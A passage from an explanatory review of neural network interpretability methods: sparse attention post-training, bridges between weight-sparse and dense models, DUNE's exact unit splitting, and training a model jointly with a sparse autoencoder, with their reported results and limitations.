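Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. Pairs of layers like this could help test decomposition methods, because researchers know which units the dense layer had to compress.

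### Fine-tuning an existing model

Pretraining a new model is expensive, so it would help if developers could make an existing one easier to analyse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. They added an on-off gate to every connection between two tokens in every attention head. The probability that the gate from token j to token i is open is

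sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key that the head already computes. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. An ordinary attention weight can be tiny but is never exactly zero, so it always lets a little information through.

Training then closes as many gates as possible without letting the prediction loss rise above a target τ. It minimises

expected number of open gates + λ(loss − τ)

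and adjusts λ along the way. If the loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to close gates becomes relatively stronger. If the loss is above the target, λ rises and the model recovers. Draye and colleagues also found that training was more stable with an extra term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

| Model | Weights trained | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left open |
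|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | All | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | Small added matrices | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses. In the 64-token texts used for GPT-2, 0.22% is fewer than ten open connections per head. The target losses correspond to perplexities about 2% and 4% higher than the originals, so the models perform slightly worse.

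To test whether the models had become simpler, the researchers looked for the smallest set of components that explained at least 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. On tasks such as continuing a repeated string of letters, the fine-tuned models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is the better evidence, because the method closes connections by design.

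The researchers then applied cross-layer transcoders to the fine-tuned model. In an ordinary model, dozens of attention heads may contribute to a single link between two latents, which makes it hard to explain why the link exists. In the fine-tuned model, most connections are closed, so only a few heads contribute.

This is the clearest case so far of a change in training making a decomposition more useful. But the benefit is in the links between latents. The method doesn't separate features in the MLP neurons, which may be as polysemantic as before. The resulting explanation is also of the fine-tuned model, and the original may work differently even if its predictions are similar. A developer who wants to rely on the explanation should therefore deploy the fine-tuned version.

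### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to explain an existing dense model without changing it. They trained a weight-sparse model alongside it and connected the two with "bridges", one before every attention layer and every MLP layer. Each bridge is an SAE whose latents have to be the sparse model's activations. Its encoder, a linear map that keeps only the largest values, turns the dense model's activations into sparse-model activations, and its linear decoder turns them back.

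Let hᵢ be the dense model's activations at bridge i, sᵢ the sparse model's, fᵢ the encoder and gᵢ the decoder. The training loss has four parts:

1. The sparse model's ordinary loss for predicting the next token.
2. The translation error in both directions, Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(hᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), hᵢ)]. NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations.
3. A penalty for runs that start in the dense model and switch to the sparse model at one of the bridges. It measures how far the final predictions are from those of the dense model.
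4. The same penalty for runs that start in the sparse model and switch to the dense one.

The last two parts matter because two models can have similar activations but use them differently. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense layers. Gao and colleagues' four-layer models have eight attention and MLP layers in total, which allows 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. They trained only on mixtures that switch between sparse and dense once.

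They then tested whether an understandable change in the sparse model had the expected effect on the dense one. For the task of closing a string, they picked a channel that was positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. They calculated how much the channel would change if the opening mark were single instead of double, and used the bridge to turn this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. If the channel is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, the full edit adds −4 times the channel's decoder direction, after a correction for the different scales of the two models. The probability that the dense model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

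The other test used code in which "while True" must be followed by a colon and "return True" by a new line. Gao and colleagues changed a channel that was strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while". This made the dense model more likely to produce a colon after a prompt ending in "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the quotation task.

Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. The edits show that the bridges found directions that affect the dense model predictably, but a direction found with a simple probe could have a similar effect, so this doesn't show that the dense model uses the same circuit. The tokens that are easy or hard to predict are mostly the same for dense and sparse models, which is some evidence that the models behave alike but little evidence about how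 they make the predictions.

The approach also has the computing needs of weight-sparse training, so Gao and colleagues would apply it only to a narrow set of behaviours in large models. They also suggest comparing each dense model with its sparse partner to study superposition and interference weights.

### Splitting units without changing the output

An SAE's reconstruction always leaves something out. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid this by dividing each unit of a trained network into subunits that add up exactly to the original. The method needs no labels and no further training:

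1. Collect the inputs that activate the unit most strongly.
2. For each of them, calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed. The contribution of unit j is its activation qⱼ times the connecting weight wⱼ.
3. Group inputs with similar patterns of contributions. If dogs and violins activate the unit through different earlier units, they end up in different groups. The algorithm chooses the number of groups itself.
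4. Create one subunit for each group and divide the original weights among them. A weight that matters much more to some groups than to the others goes only to their subunits. All the subunits share the remaining weights equally.
5. Add the subunits together before passing the result to the rest of the network.

Suppose a unit computes 2q₁ + 3q₂ + q₃, where q₁ responds to dogs, q₂ to violins and q₃ to both. The method could split it into a dog subunit, 2q₁ + 0.5q₃, and a violin subunit, 3q₂ + 0.5q₃. If a picture of a dog gives q = (2, 0, 1), the original unit outputs 5, the sum of 4.5 from the dog subunit and 0.5 from the violin subunit.

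The divided weights always add up to the originals, so the exact match is guaranteed and isn't evidence that the groups are meaningful. A random division would match just as well. But random divisions did substantially worse on the interpretability measures, so the grouping does improve interpretability.

Bağcı and colleagues tested the method mainly on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision model. They compared it with SAEs that also had eight times as many latents as the layer has outputs. Coherence measures how similar the images that most strongly activate a unit are. Predictability measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on all test images. For both, a perfect score is 100. Accuracy is measured on image classification, with the method's output replacing the original activations.

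| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Accuracy | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% | 100% |
| BatchTopK SAE | 50.6 | 30.0 | 82.1% | 89.2% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE leads clearly in coherence but by only about one point in predictability. When vision-language models compared pairs of image sets, they chose DUNE's units in 67% of cases. They chose units from Semi-NMF, an older linear method, in 78% of cases, but that method explained only 57% of the variance.

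The layer becomes larger, but computation rises only moderately because only one layer changed. Processing a batch of images took 17% longer than with the original network and used 15% more memory. Standard SAEs added about 9–11% to both time and memory.

DUNE gives up sparsity to be exact. Most of its roughly 6,000 subunits are nonzero on any input, and many are negative. It also splits each unit separately, so subunits from different units may represent the same concept.

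The method doesn't make the network itself less polysemantic either. The subunits are summed before the next step, so later layers still receive the same mixed values. The units in the DINOv2 experiment are also MLP outputs with no activation function, so they are not neurons in the usual sense. DUNE shows which earlier neurons contribute to each meaning of an output, but not how later layers distinguish the meanings.

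People can still use the subunits to edit a model. Bağcı and colleagues removed objects such as cakes and dogs from a vision-language model's image descriptions by changing the subunits that supported each object. At several levels of removal, this preserved more of the other objects in the description than editing the original units or SAE latents did.

Results in language models were mixed. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 270M, DUNE scored highest when a language model predicted how strongly a unit would respond to new text, but some SAEs and transcoders did better on three other tests. The ranking depended partly on the threshold for counting a response as active. When only responses above a quarter of a unit's maximum counted, DUNE had the best score for automated descriptions, at 85.5. In another layer and another model, its rank varied by measure.

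DUNE could also help test the argument for combining both approaches, because it splits a unit only if it finds more than one group of inputs. In one configuration, it split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units. If a change in training made neurons less polysemantic, DUNE should split fewer of them under the same settings. The count depends on those settings, so it would be most useful for comparing networks with the same architecture and data.

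### Training the model and the SAE together

A developer could add the SAE's error to the model's own loss during training, instead of decomposing the model afterwards. The model would then learn activations that the SAE can reconstruct. *Training for Interpretability* describes this as the planned next experiment, partly to find out whether the higher reconstruction error came from training the SAE after the model.

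Little existing work trains a network jointly with the components that decompose it. Levinson trained two SAEs together on a language model, with no indication that the model itself changed. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and its bridges together, but to match an existing dense model. Guide Labs came closer with Steerling-8B, whose concept module was trained together with the rest of the network.

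If a joint loss used the plain squared error, a model could lower it by shrinking its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights, as it can with an L1 penalty, without making the features any easier to separate. Dividing the error by the variance of the activations, much as Gao and colleagues do for their bridges, would prevent this.

Rare features are a harder problem. A model could make its activations easier to reconstruct by dropping features that barely affect the average prediction loss, and some of these could matter for safety. A good result would therefore have to show that joint training preserves the knowledge an ordinary model would have, including rare facts, and that the activations are also easier to decompose with a new SAE trained afterwards.
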